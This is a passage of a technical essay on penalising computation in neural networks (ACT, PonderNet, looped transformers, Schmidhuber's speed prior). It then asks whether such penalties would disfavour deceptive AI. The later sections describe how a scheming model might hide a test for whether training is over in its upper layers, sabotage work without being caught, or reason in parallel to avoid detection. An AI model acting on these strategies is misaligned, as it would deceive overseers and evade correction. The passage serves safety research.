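and an intervention adds a charge of $c$ nats for every layer by which the answer settles later. The lowest point of the sum is at $s_0 - c/k$. Moving the answer down by $\Delta$ layers therefore takes a charge of $c = k\Delta$ and raises the next-token loss by $k\Delta^2/2$.

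Dropout raised the final loss of the 3.9-billion-parameter model by 0.013 nats. Nobody measured how far it moved the typical settling layer, but if the shift was eight layers earlier (an invented figure), then $k$ is about 0.0004, and a penalty of 0.003 nats per layer would have been enough to cause it. Raising the probability of the right word from 0.500 to 0.502 lowers the loss on that word by more than 0.003 nats. The true $k$ may be even smaller, because this model also trained with a fifth less computation, which would normally raise the loss.

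The standard objective seems to constrain the settling layer only weakly, at least within the range these experiments explored. That counts against a strong built-in preference for early answers but doesn't rule out a weak one. Because the loss changes so little with the settling layer, even a weak preference could have visible effects. So could other small influences, such as the normalisation, the order in which layers were added to the model, or which layers were skipped during training. The grown models suggest that training may not reach the settling layer with the lowest loss, in which case the starting point also matters.

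Average loss can also hide large differences in reasoning ability. The ordinary model and LIDAS have the same loss to two decimal places but differ by 12 points on reasoning primitives. The few tokens that decide whether an answer is right barely affect an average over all text, so training changes that make little difference to loss on ordinary prose could make much more difference on arithmetic. Consistent with this, Llama 3 8B had better perplexity on Wikipedia after LayerSkip but scored nine points lower on GSM8K.

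Llama 3 8B may also have been harder to change because it had already trained on a thousand or more tokens per parameter. The models in *Don't Drop Dropout* that lose so little by exiting early had trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The researchers also trained some smaller models for longer, but did not test early exits in those runs. Dropout raised the final loss of these models by about half a per cent or less. The settling layer may therefore be easy to move early in training and harder to move later.

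## Charging the model for computation during training

An exit loss rewards a model for predicting well at early layers but doesn't penalize it for running the remaining layers. Some networks can stop before the last step and are trained with a loss that increases with the number of steps they take. They show how penalizing extra steps affects a network, and what happens without that penalty.

Most of these networks are looped, like the depth-recurrent transformer in the first section, so they stop early by applying their shared block fewer times.

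### Adaptive Computation Time

Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, introduced the method that most later work builds on, usually called ACT. It lets a network update its state several times on each input. After update $n$, a halting unit turns the state $s_n$ into a number between 0 and 1:

$$h_n = \sigma(w \cdot s_n + b)$$

The network stops at the first step $N$ where the halting values so far add up to at least 0.99. Its output is a weighted average of the outputs at all the steps. Each step before the last has its halting value as its weight, and the last step gets the remainder,

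$$R = 1 - \sum_{n=1}^{N-1} h_n$$

so that the weights add up to 1. The charge for computation is the ponder cost, $N + R$, which joins the prediction loss with a weight $\tau$:

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}} = \mathcal{L} + \tau (N + R)$$

Suppose the halting values are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4.

| Step | Halting value | Running total | Weight in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
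| 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

The total passes 0.99 at step 3, so $N = 3$, $R = 0.2$ and the ponder cost is 3.2. With $\tau = 0.01$, this adds 0.032 to the loss.

Gradient descent uses the slope of the ponder cost with respect to each halting value. A tiny change in a halting value normally leaves $N$ at 3, so the step count has a slope of zero, but the remainder does change. Raising the second halting value from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers $R$ to 0.1 and the ponder cost to 3.1. When that value reaches 0.69, the running total reaches 0.99 at step 2 and the network stops there. Now $N = 2$ and $R = 0.7$, so the cost jumps from 3.01 down to 2.7. The slope is undefined at a jump, and Graves ignores the jumps by treating $N$ as a constant. (*Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time* (2017) plots them.) The cost then has a slope of −1 with respect to every halting value before the last. The step count contributes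 nothing to the gradient, but training still shrinks the remainder by raising the earlier halting values until the network stops one step sooner.

Raising an early halting value also moves weight from the last step's output to an earlier one. Training keeps moving weight this way as long as the prediction loss rises by less than $\tau$ per unit of weight. So the charge can make the network stop at step 2 even when the answer there is slightly worse than the one at step 3, whereas the ordinary next-token loss alone would always favour the better answer.

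Another way to penalize computation is to treat each halting value as a probability of stopping and penalize the expected number of steps. Graves found that networks learned to exploit this penalty by setting the first halting value just below the threshold, keeping the next ones at zero and stopping many steps later. With a first value of 0.98 and a stop at step 10, the expected number of steps is $0.98 \times 1 + 0.02 \times 10 = 1.18$, so the network runs ten steps but is penalized for only 1.18. The last output has a weight of only 0.02, but the network makes its vector large enough to dominate the average.

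Researchers have also applied the charge to a stack of distinct layers. *Spatially Adaptive Computation Time for Residual Networks* (2016) gives each residual block of an image network a halting score and charges for the number of blocks used plus the remainder. In such a stack, the network can avoid the upper layers only by stopping before them, so the charge directly rewards finishing in the lower ones.

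### Heavier and lighter charges

According to Graves, a network with no limit on computation tends to keep computing on each input for as long as possible. He trained 20 networks at each of many values of $\tau$, which sets the size of the penalty on computation, to see how much that size matters.

One task was parity, in which the network receives a list of 64 numbers, some of them 1 or −1 and the rest 0, and has to output whether the number of 1s is odd. Networks without ACT got almost 40 per cent wrong, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With ACT and $\tau$ at 0.03 or below, the average error was under 5 per cent. In the more successful networks, the number of steps grew roughly in line with the number of non-zero inputs. When $\tau$ was too high, networks took about the same number of steps for every input and made more errors on harder ones.

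In a task that chains logic gates, networks with a time penalty $\tau$ of 0.01 or below made almost no errors. As the penalty rose further, they fell to using one step per input and did no better than networks without ACT, which got about 20 per cent of sequences wrong. This is a clear case of premature stopping, since the same networks could have solved the task with more steps.

In the addition task, every value of $\tau$ led to a perfect solution, but networks with a heavier penalty on computation learned from fewer examples. The most efficient networks used about one step per digit, as in long addition by hand. In the sorting task, the best networks cut the error from about 12 to 6 per cent but used roughly nine times as much computation as networks without ACT. So no single value of $\tau$ suits every task, and Graves lists this sensitivity as a weakness of the method.

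When predicting the next character of Wikipedia text, by contrast, the networks took few extra steps, and their error was similar with and without ACT at every value of $\tau$. If this carries over to transformers, penalizing computation could reduce the amount used on ordinary text with little increase in loss, much as layer dropout made early exits far better while barely changing the final loss.

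### Universal Transformers

Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018) applied ACT to transformers in *Universal Transformers*. Their model applies one shared layer repeatedly, and each position has its own halting values. When a position halts, the model copies its state forward unchanged so that positions still running can attend to it. This avoids the missing keys and values that early exit causes in a stack of distinct layers.

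On questions about short stories, the model used an average of 2.3 steps per position when the answer depended on one fact, 3.1 when it depended on two and 3.8 when it depended on three. Much of the difference came from a few positions. In the three-fact stories, many positions halted after one or two steps, and only a few ran longer. Those stories were also longer and contained more irrelevant sentences, which the model seems to have learned to ignore.

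Halting improved perplexity on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict a word that depends on several preceding sentences. The model with halting averaged 8.2 steps and had a perplexity of 142. Models with a fixed 6, 8 or 9 steps had perplexities of 319, 202 and 239, so the improvement didn't come just from running more steps. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that the penalty on computation acts as a regulariser by encouraging fewer steps for some symbols while allowing more for others. But accuracy differed much less, at 19 per cent with halting and 17 or 18 without, and halting made translation slightly worse.

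According to *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026), later versions of the Universal Transformer often left out ACT. Interest in learned halting revived only in 2025 and 2026.

### A prior on when to stop

Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, changed both the stopping rule and the charge. In PonderNet, the halting value $\lambda_n$ is the probability of stopping at step $n$ given that the network has not stopped already. The overall probability of stopping there is

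$$p_n = \lambda_n \prod_{j=1}^{n-1} (1 - \lambda_j)$$

With values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, the probabilities are 0.3, 0.35 and 0.14, which leaves 0.21 for later steps. If three steps is the limit, the third step can take the leftover 0.21, which raises its probability to 0.35.

ACT averages the outputs and scores the average. PonderNet scores every step's output separately and averages the losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{n} p_n \mathcal{L}_n + \beta\, D(p \,\|\, \pi)$$

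Suppose the losses at the three steps are 1.0, 0.4 and 0.3. The expected loss is $0.3 \times 1.0 + 0.35 \times 0.4 + 0.35 \times 0.3 = 0.545$. A network can no longer get around the penalty by making its last vector huge, because the expected loss includes 0.3 times the loss at step 1 whatever happens later.

The other term is the KL divergence between the halting distribution and a prior $\pi$ that the researchers choose. They use a geometric prior, in which the chance of stopping is the same at every step, $\lambda_p$, so that the average number of steps is $1/\lambda_p$. Writing out the divergence shows where the price is:

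$$D(p \,\|\, \pi) = -H(p) - \ln(1-\lambda_p)\,\mathbb{E}[n] + \text{constant}$$

Here $H(p)$ is the entropy of the halting distribution, which is larger when the probability is more spread out, and $\mathbb{E}[n]$ is the expected number of steps. The geometric prior therefore adds a fixed penalty of $-\ln(1-\lambda_p)$ for each expected step and a reward for spreading the halting probability over many steps. The formula both penalises steps and encourages exploration, although Banino and colleagues describe their method as encouraging exploration instead of explicitly minimising steps.

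The network solved parity with every prior tested except $\lambda_p = 0.9$, which corresponds to an average of about one step. The charge doesn't seem large enough to explain this failure. With the paper's weight of $\beta = 0.01$, always stopping at step 5 adds about 0.09 nats more to the loss than always stopping at step 1, while solving the task would lower the loss by up to 0.69 nats. A likelier cause is that the network never learned to use the later steps. If its halting distribution follows the prior, the loss at step 5 has less than one ten-thousandth of the total weight, so training barely improves the answer there, and continuing to that step brings no benefit. A charge can therefore cause a network to stop too early even when further computation could lower the loss by more than the charge adds.

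With $\lambda_p = 0.1$, the prior averaged ten steps, but the network settled at about three. Most of the computation that the prior allowed was unnecessary for this task.

Banino and colleagues trained networks on lists with 1 to 48 non-zero numbers, then tested them on harder lists with 49 to 96. PonderNet was almost perfectly accurate, while ACT did no better than guessing. PonderNet also increased its average to about five steps, nearly twice as many as in the ordinary parity test, so the penalty on computation had not limited it to the number of steps that was enough in training.

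### Rationing computation

Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Depths*, reduced computation in transformers with distinct layers by giving some layers a fixed capacity. A small router gives each token a score $r_i$, and only the $k$ tokens with the highest scores pass through the layer. Their streams become

$$x_i + r_i f_i(\tilde{X})$$

where $f_i(\tilde{X})$ is the layer's update for token $i$, calculated from the selected tokens alone. The other tokens keep their old vectors. Because the score multiplies the update, gradient descent can train the router through the ordinary next-token loss.

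The best version limited how many tokens every second layer could process. In a text of 2,048 tokens, each limited layer processed 256 (12.5 per cent), and the rest skipped it. The other layers processed every token, so a token went through about 56 per cent of the layers on average.

Raposo and colleagues compared these models with ordinary transformers given the same total computation for training, so a model that needs less computation to run could be larger or train on more text. Mixture-of-Depths improved the training objective by up to 1.5 per cent. One 220-million-parameter version slightly outperformed the best ordinary model of that size and completed each training step at least 60 per cent faster. It matters which tokens skip, because choosing tokens at random instead of with a trained router gave drastically worse results.

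Mixture-of-Depths training doesn't reward the model for using less computation, because each layer processes a fixed share of the tokens. A layer with room for one token in eight processes one whether all eight are easy or all eight are hard. Under a penalty such as ACT's, the model could use fewer steps in total on an easy passage and more on a hard one. The Mixture-of-Depths paper also found that the best such model for a given training budget used as much computation per pass as the best ordinary transformer, because the computation saved by skipping layers went into a larger model.

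Rationing makes tokens compete for places in a layer, but each limited layer has its own places, so the competition doesn't favor using early layers over late ones. Each router also makes a fresh choice, so a token that skipped several early layers can enter a later one. Raposo and colleagues found tokens that passed through relatively few layers overall but still used late ones. They think this may be useful because such a token can then attend to others that went through all the middle layers. Saving computation in this way therefore doesn't require a model to settle its answers early.

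### Looped language models

*Mixture-of-Recursions* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) combines rationing with looping. In its main design, all tokens go through the shared block once, two-thirds go through a second time and one-third a third time. A router picks the tokens that continue, and a token that drops out can't return, so this amounts to early stopping. The shares are fixed in advance, so the average is always two loops per token.

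The table compares models that used the same total computation for training. The score is the average accuracy on six benchmarks.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Training tokens (billions) | Loss | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 315 | 20 | 2.782 | 42.3 |
| Two loops for every token | 167 | 20 | 2.808 | 42.6 |
| Up to two loops, routed | 167 | 27 | 2.751 | 43.1 |
| Three loops for every token | 118 | 20 | 2.847 | 41.5 |
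| Up to three loops, routed | 118 | 30 | 2.793 | 42.6 |

Routing let the models train on more text, but it also helped when the amount of text was the same. With 20 billion training tokens, the three-loop model had a lower loss with routing than without it (2.825 against 2.847) and used a third less computation. In another version, the router chose each token's number of loops at the start, and an extra loss term kept about the same number of tokens at each loop count. That version had a higher loss, 2.916, perhaps because it is hard to tell how much processing a token needs before doing any of it.

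*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Ouro, which was trained on 7.7 trillion tokens without rationing computation. The smaller version of Ouro runs a stack of 24 layers up to four times. After each loop, a gate gives the probability of stopping. The training loss averages the losses from each loop, weighted by these probabilities, as in PonderNet.

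Zhu and colleagues explain what happens if one trains such a gate on the prediction loss alone. Later loops usually predict better, so the gate gives them more weight. They then receive more of the training signal and improve further, which draws still more weight to them, until the model always uses every loop. This agrees with Graves's remark about unpenalised networks, and it is evidence against a hidden charge for computation in the next-token loss. When the model can choose how long to run and pays nothing, training drives it towards the maximum. (The evidence is coarse, because the choice is between whole loops of 24 layers. An answer could still settle early or late within a loop.)

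To prevent this collapse, Ouro uses the same KL term as PonderNet but with a uniform prior. If each of $T$ loops has a prior probability of $1/T$, the divergence is

$$D(p \,\|\, \pi) = \ln T - H(p)$$

which doesn't contain the expected number of steps. Always stopping after the first of four loops costs exactly as much as always stopping after the fourth, 1.39 nats before multiplying by $\beta$. The term penalises only predictability. It can still reduce the average number of loops, by pulling a model that would otherwise use all four towards a more even spread.

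The next table compares priors for a model with four loops. The last column gives the extra penalty, before multiplying by $\beta$, for always stopping after the fourth loop instead of the first.

| Prior | Loop 1 | Loop 2 | Loop 3 | Loop 4 | Extra cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Geometric, 0.1, rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
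| Geometric, 0.5, rescaled | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 2.08 |
| Geometric, 0.9, rescaled | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| Geometric, 0.1, leftover given to the last loop | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.73 | −1.99 |

The last row shows that a geometric prior doesn't always favour stopping early. A geometric distribution has no last step, so researchers have to cut it off somewhere. If they give all the leftover probability to the last loop and $\lambda_p$ is small, the penalty on computation becomes a reward for running to the end.

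Zhu and colleagues compared geometric priors from 0.1 to 0.9 with a uniform prior in a 776-million-parameter model. The uniform prior gave the lowest training loss, and the gap widened as the geometric prior favored early stopping more strongly. The loss also swung more late in training with the geometric priors, which they consider consistent with the gate collapsing prematurely onto the first loops. If the plotted loss is the weighted average, part of the gap comes from the weighting itself, since a geometric prior puts more weight on the loops with the worst predictions. But the weighting can't explain why the uniform prior also gave better accuracy for the same average number of loops.

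After pretraining, Zhu and colleagues froze the language model and trained the gate again with something closer to a penalty on computation. The training label for continuing depends on how much the extra loop lowers the loss on that token, and it exceeds one half when the improvement is more than 0.005 nats. The penalty is mild, because even with no improvement the label is about 0.44, which favors stopping only slightly. Since the rest of the model is frozen, the penalty can affect when the model stops but not how soon it has an answer.

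The table gives accuracy for the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro when it runs a fixed number of loops. The results on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, come from a version fine-tuned for reasoning.

| Test | 1 loop | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (%) | 41.2 | 60.4 | 66.7 | 67.5 | 64.5 |
| CommonsenseQA (%) | 44.6 | 68.0 | 74.4 | 75.4 | 73.6 |
| OlympiadBench (%) | 2.2 | 59.7 | 70.7 | 71.6 | 66.8 |

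Most of the benefit comes from the second loop, and the fourth adds little, so the model with the retrained gate needs an average of only 2.5 loops to score about 66 per cent on MMLU. With the gate from pretraining alone, it scores about 64 per cent. A simple rule that stops looping once the state barely changes comes within one or two points of the retrained gate. A similar rule worked badly for early exits in ordinary transformers. It may work better here because looped models learn to produce usable answers from the same block after every loop.

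Other recent models use one or the other of these objectives. *CHASE* (2026) adds an Ouro-style gate to a looped state-space model, an alternative to the transformer, with an entropy term to prevent collapse onto a single number of loops. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026) describes another 2026 model, AdaPonderLM, which still uses a ponder penalty. Entropy terms don't always prevent collapse. In experiments on binary addition, *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) found that a PonderNet-style objective with an entropy term often collapsed towards a single stopping time, and that training the stopping rule by reinforcement learning was more stable.

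### Do harder inputs get more steps?

On synthetic tasks such as parity and answering questions about stories, networks trained with a penalty on computation often take more steps on harder inputs. But in the logic task, some of Graves's networks took more than ten steps to evaluate a single gate, the easiest input they could receive.

It is less clear what "harder" should mean for ordinary text. Graves found that his character-level networks took extra steps at spaces between words, and more at commas and full stops, presumably to prepare for the next word or clause. They took no extra steps on random ID numbers, which are very hard to predict no matter how much computation is used. In Raposo and colleagues' preliminary analysis, tokens that used more layers tended to have less certain predictions. Bae and colleagues conclude from one example that the number of loops follows a token's importance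 to the meaning. In that example, content words like "Drugs" got three loops, but "and" got two, more than the one loop given to moderately important words.

Ouro's results suggest that extra loops help most on problems that need several steps of reasoning. Going from one loop to four raised its MMLU score by 156 per cent on elementary mathematics and 143 per cent on formal logic, but by only 8 per cent on global facts.

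A model can have answers ready sooner on easy problems even when training doesn't penalise computation. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, trained small looped transformers on arithmetic expressions with up to ten operations. Some runs used a learned gate to weight each loop's loss, and others used fixed weights, which makes the objective an exit loss. The models trained with fixed weights still developed states that reflected problem difficulty, and stopping them when they were confident often worked as well as a learned gate or better. They then fitted new gates to frozen models and found that the learned gates' weaker results came mainly from how joint training had affected the intermediate states. A gate that gives some loops more weight during training also determines which loops learn to give good answers.

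## Whether any of these pressures is a speed prior

With a ponder cost, gradient descent trades off better answers against the extra steps they take. The term "speed prior" comes from earlier theoretical work on prediction, which described a similar trade-off for computer programs in general.

### Schmidhuber's speed prior

Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction describes how to guess the continuation of a string of bits from its start. Each program $p$ that could have printed the string gets a weight of $2^{-|p|}$, where $|p|$ is the program's length in bits. Shorter programs therefore get more weight, regardless of how long they run.

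Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a prior in 2002 that takes running time into account. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, describe it through a procedure called FAST, which runs all programs in phases. In phase $i$, each program of at most $i$ bits runs for $2^{i-|p|}$ steps. Every program therefore gets twice as long in each phase as in the one before, and a program gets half as long as one that is a bit shorter. The weight of a string $x$ is

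$$S(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} 2^{-i} \sum_{p \to_i x} 2^{-|p|}$$

where the inner sum covers the programs that print $x$ in phase $i$. A slow program misses the early phases, which have the largest weights. Filan and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor, the formula is the same as

$$\sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-2|p|}}{t(p,x)}$$

where $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps that program $p$ takes to print $x$. Doubling the running time halves the weight.

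Take two programs that print the same string.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 bits | 12 bits |
| Running time | 1,024 steps | 16 steps |
| Weight by length alone | $2^{-10}$ | $2^{-12}$ |
| First phase in which it finishes | 20 | 16 |
| Weight under the speed prior | $2^{-29}$ | $2^{-27}$ |

A has four times the weight of B when only length counts, but a quarter of B's weight once running time also counts. If A took 2,048 steps, it would first finish in phase 21 and its weight would halve again.

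Filan and colleagues name two properties that justify calling this a speed prior. First, the strings that no program can print within $t$ steps have a total weight of at most about $1/t$. Second, as a string gets longer, programs much slower than a known fast one stop contributing to its weight. Their variant, which replaces $2^{-2|p|}$ with $2^{-|p|}$, also has both properties.

Both formulas also penalize longer programs. In Schmidhuber's, one extra bit carries the same penalty as running four times as long, so the original speed prior also favors simple programs.

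### Why hidden goals might cost extra computation

Alignment researchers use "speed prior" more loosely, for almost any preference for models that compute less. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger (2022) includes penalties on a program's average or longest running time and on a circuit's size or depth. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of logic gates. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates that a signal passes through.

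Their interest comes from a worry about deceptive alignment. Training might produce a model that has a goal its developers did not intend and can detect that it is being trained. Such a model might do well on its task only so that training leaves its goal alone, then act on the goal later. Hubinger argues in the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) that deceptive alignment is the default outcome and the source of most of the existential risk from AI.

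Christiano (2018), in *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?*, asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could contain such a schemer, and suspected that it could not. If part of a circuit reasons about whether to predict well, replacing that part with the answer "yes" would give a smaller circuit that works just as well and could never choose to predict badly. This is hard to prove because the reasoning might be tangled up with the rest of the circuit, or even encrypted, so that no efficient procedure could remove it. Christiano also thought the question mattered little in itself, since almost all realistic training strongly favors simplicity.

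*Musings on the Speed Prior* applies the idea to training. An honest model and a deceptive one both have to work out how to do the task, but the deceptive one also has to work out that doing the task serves its goal. A penalty on computation might therefore favour the honest model.

A related hope is that a speed prior would favor models that report what they know. A model could answer questions by looking up its own knowledge or by simulating what a human would believe. Simulating a human's whole picture of the world to answer one question looks like more work. Hubinger replies that translating the model's own knowledge into human terms might take a much longer program, and the extra length could outweigh the time saved.

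That problem affects deception too. A strong enough penalty on running time produces a lookup table of the training data, so any usable speed prior also needs a preference for simplicity, and the deceptive model may be the simpler one. The deceptive model might also store the conclusion "do well in training" in memory and then need computation only to look it up.

Hubinger's other main objection is that fast programs can fail on new data. For example, a model might learn to simulate balls bouncing in a box from examples in which balls mostly hit their neighbours. It can save time by never checking whether distant balls collide, but its predictions then fail once the balls mix. A simple program would check every pair. More varied training data would reduce this problem.

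Hubinger also raises evidence from double descent, the finding that networks barely large enough to fit their training data often do worse on new data than smaller or larger ones. If speed means small size, selecting for it would pick out exactly those networks. But a commenter points out that such experiments usually vary a network's width, which leaves its number of sequential steps unchanged. Hubinger's own answer to the double descent evidence is that networks with very different ratios of width to depth perform about equally well, so a heavy penalty on depth alone need not do much harm. The experiments with layer dropout in language models also suggest this. Hubinger doubts that a speed prior could prevent deception on its own but thinks that moving towards speed would probably make models safer.

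### The minimal-circuits argument

*Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (Hubinger, 2019) gives a reason to think Christiano's hope fails. It considers tasks that involve learning, such as classifying a picture after seeing some labelled examples. With enough such tasks, the smallest circuit may contain a general learning procedure instead of a ready-made solution to each task. Suppose a stored solution takes 1,000 gates and a general learning procedure takes a million. Storing solutions to 100 tasks takes only 100,000 gates, but storing solutions to 10,000 tasks takes ten million, which is more than the learning procedure needs.

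The smallest circuit then searches for a good policy and runs it. A penalty on the circuit's computation does not carry over to the policy it finds, because the quickest search is not a search for the quickest policy. A fast search will probably settle on policies that are easy to find, which are likely to be simple. If simple policies are sometimes deceptive, the smallest circuit will sometimes find and run a deceptive one, even though no part of the circuit is superfluous.

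One commenter objects that a pressure that removes needless deception should also remove needless search. People use machine learning because they can't write down the direct solution, which would be faster if they had it. Hubinger replies that search is probably faster for some tasks, such as finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function. There are so many of these functions that looking up the answer would probably take longer than following the slope downhill.

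Another commenter notes that the formal proof does not depend on the circuit performing a search or on its behaviour being deceptive. It shows only that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks is deceptive on one of them, one can combine the set into a single task whose smallest circuit is deceptive. Hubinger agrees that the proof is more general than it looks and says that the part about search is meant to make its assumption plausible. The argument therefore rests on the claim that fast searches sometimes find deceptive policies, which is plausible but which the post does not establish.

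### Length and time together

An anonymous post, *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022), defends a mixture of the two preferences. It compares three cartoon programs.

| Program | What it stores | What it does on each input | Length compared with honest | Time compared with honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | A goal close to the training goal | Pursues that goal | – | – |
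| Simple deceptive | Only a very simple goal of its own | Works out that it should do well in training, and how | Shorter | Longer |
| Fast deceptive | Both goals and a test for whether training is over | Runs the test, then pursues one of the goals | Slightly longer | Slightly longer |

The fast deceptive program loses to the honest one on both counts. The simple deceptive program is shorter but slower, so the outcome depends on the exchange rate. If it saves $K$ bits and takes $\Delta t$ extra steps, and each step costs as much as $\gamma$ bits, the honest program wins when

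$$\gamma\,\Delta t > K$$

The post argues that storing a fact usually takes less work than deriving it again, because a search has to go through several wrong candidates first. The post calls this a vague intuition and asks for evidence.

Schmidhuber's speed prior would help the honest program very little, because its penalty in bits, $2|p| + \log_2 t$, grows only logarithmically with the number of steps $t$. If the honest program takes 10,000 steps and the deceptive one takes 10,010, the extra steps lower the deceptive program's weight by 0.1 per cent. If the honest program is one bit longer, its weight falls by 75 per cent. A ponder cost penalizes every step equally, so it could be a much stronger deterrent than Schmidhuber's prior.

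The post proposes a limit on passes through the network, though, rather than a ponder cost. It notes that networks run a fixed number of layers and supposes that ordinary gradients can't adjust how many times a network runs, although Graves had found a way to do this in 2016. Its method is to start with a low limit and raise it only until performance is good enough. This works only while the limit is tight. If the honest program needs 20 passes and the deceptive one needs 22, a limit of 21 keeps the deceptive one out. A limit of 24 lets both in, and leaving passes unused gives training no reason to prefer either. The post also accepts that its argument fails if a system has memory that lasts from one episode to the next, since the system could then do the extra reasoning once and reuse the result.

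### How much the extra reasoning would cost

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) distinguishes several kinds of extra reasoning that a schemer has to do. It has to conclude that doing well in training serves its goal, which seems easy. It has to keep checking whether it is time to act, which could be hard if developers monitor it closely and set traps. If it also sabotages its work in the meantime, it has to avoid getting caught.

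To estimate how much time a schemer's extra reasoning takes, Carlsmith imagines a network with 1,000 layers that can take up to 10,000 steps in sequence on each input. If the schemer needs ten steps to reach its conclusion and can't start on its task until then, it uses 0.1 per cent of the available steps. But a schemer can have a simpler goal, which saves parameters. Carlsmith assumes that representing a concept such as honesty takes at most a million of a trillion parameters, or 0.0001 per cent. The share of steps used looks a thousand times as large as the share of parameters saved, and Carlsmith guesses that the extra time matters more.

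A percentage of steps can't be compared directly with a percentage of parameters, however, because which one counts for more depends on how gradient descent treats them. The first figure also depends on the number of layers. At ten steps per layer, the conclusion takes up one layer, which is 1.25 per cent of an 80-layer model.

Carlsmith calls the calculation initial and hazy. It may not apply to models that do the extra reasoning in parallel with the task, or that store its result. Other factors could also outweigh differences this small, such as when developers stop training or how much reasoning they let a model write out.

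### Does gradient descent already supply one?

All these proposals assume that developers would have to add a penalty on computation. In a comment under *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, a review of the arguments, a reader asked whether gradient descent already prefers minimal depth. The reader cites the classifier results of Galanti and colleagues, the short gradient paths that Veit and colleagues found, and work on a bias towards low-rank functions, whose outputs vary in few directions. If such a bias exists, the reader suggests, adjusting its cause would be the most straightforward way to tune a network's preference for speed. The review says it is unclear how directly its notions of a speed prior apply to neural networks.

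*Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* (2022) offers a definition that one can apply. Training has a speed prior if, given two programs that perform equally well, it favours the one that uses less computation. For a neural network, this suggests three tests:

- If two models have the same prediction loss, does an extra step still cost something?
- Does the cost rise with each step, or are steps free up to a fixed limit?
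- Does the cost fall on the computation itself, or only on how late the answer becomes readable?

An ordinary transformer always runs all its layers, so every model that training could produce has the same literal running time, and the factor $1/t$ in Schmidhuber's formula doesn't affect comparisons between them. To allow running times to differ, the table counts a layer as a step only if its update helps produce the output.

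| Pressure | Extra step costs something at equal loss | Cost rises with each step | Cost falls on the computation itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short gradient paths | Perhaps, early in training | Yes, while the model is learning | Partly, and at any height in the stack |
| Weight decay | Sometimes | Only in some designs | No, on the size of the weights |
| Depth limit | No | No, steps are free up to the limit | Yes |
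| Preparation for later tokens | No | No, the pressure fades once enough layers remain | No, on when a result becomes available |
| Exit losses | Yes, if the step delays the answer | Yes, for each exit that the answer misses | No, on when the answer is readable |
| Ponder costs | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Among the pressures that arise without anyone adding them, short gradient paths come closest to a speed prior. Each block on a path shrinks the gradient, so a function that needs many large successive changes may be slow to learn. But this affects which functions the network learns first, and doesn't penalize a function it has already learned. Once two models fit the data equally well, little gradient remains on any path. Many small steps also incur almost no penalty, as the simulated orbit example showed.

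Looped transformers show most clearly why weight decay is not a speed prior. Running the same block four times gives the same weight penalty as running it once. Weight decay penalizes the weights that store a computation, not the number of times it runs, so it resembles the length term in Schmidhuber's formula more than the time term.

Exit losses leave the upper layers free to do anything that doesn't spoil the later predictions.

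Ponder costs pass all three tests, but only in networks that can stop computing early, and only if the objective penalizes each step. Ouro's uniform prior doesn't penalize steps, so it fails the first test.

Ordinary language model pretraining involves only the first four pressures in the table, and none of them is a speed prior. The classifier results cited in the comment don't change this, because they show no penalty for using more layers.

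The low-rank argument is that multiplying many matrices in a row tends to preserve only a few directions of the input, so a function that needs many directions should have to use few layers. But a residual connection passes every direction on unchanged, so this effect should be much weaker in a transformer than in a plain stack of matrices.

### What a depth bias would do to hidden goals

Even a real bias towards shallow computation might do little against deception. Suppose an honest model needs 30 layers to answer a hard question, and a schemer needs ten layers to decide whether to cooperate. If the schemer has to decide before it starts on the question, it needs 40 layers. But each layer can run several computations in parallel, so the schemer could work on the question and the decision at the same time and combine the results at the end. It might then need only 31 layers, and a bias against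 depth would barely favor the honest model.

Christiano's argument was about the total number of gates in a circuit, wherever they are. Deciding whether to cooperate uses weights and space in the residual stream even when it adds no depth, so a penalty on total computation would apply to reasoning that a penalty on depth misses. *Musings on the Speed Prior* favours circuit size for a different reason: it combines speed and simplicity without anyone having to choose how to weight them against each other. However, an ordinary transformer of a given size has the same number of operations and layers whatever its weights are.

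Finishing an answer early also frees the upper layers for other work. If a 32-layer model has its answer by layer 20, the remaining 12 layers could, for example, run the fast deceptive program's test for whether training is over. When the test is negative, the upper layers don't change the answer, and any readout shows it settling at layer 20. On the one input where the test is positive, they replace the answer.

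An override of this kind would not require an unusual mechanism, since GPT-J's late attention layers already seem to replace correct answers on mislabelled prompts. Developers could keep the upper layers from interfering by stopping the computation at layer 20, but not by training the model to have its answer ready by then and still running the other 12 layers.

A language model can also spread its reasoning over many tokens, since it makes a new pass through the layers for each one. A limit on depth restricts what it can work out before writing the next token, but it can get past that limit by writing out intermediate steps. Carlsmith suggests making models do their planning in text that people can read.

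### Could a weak bias be enough?

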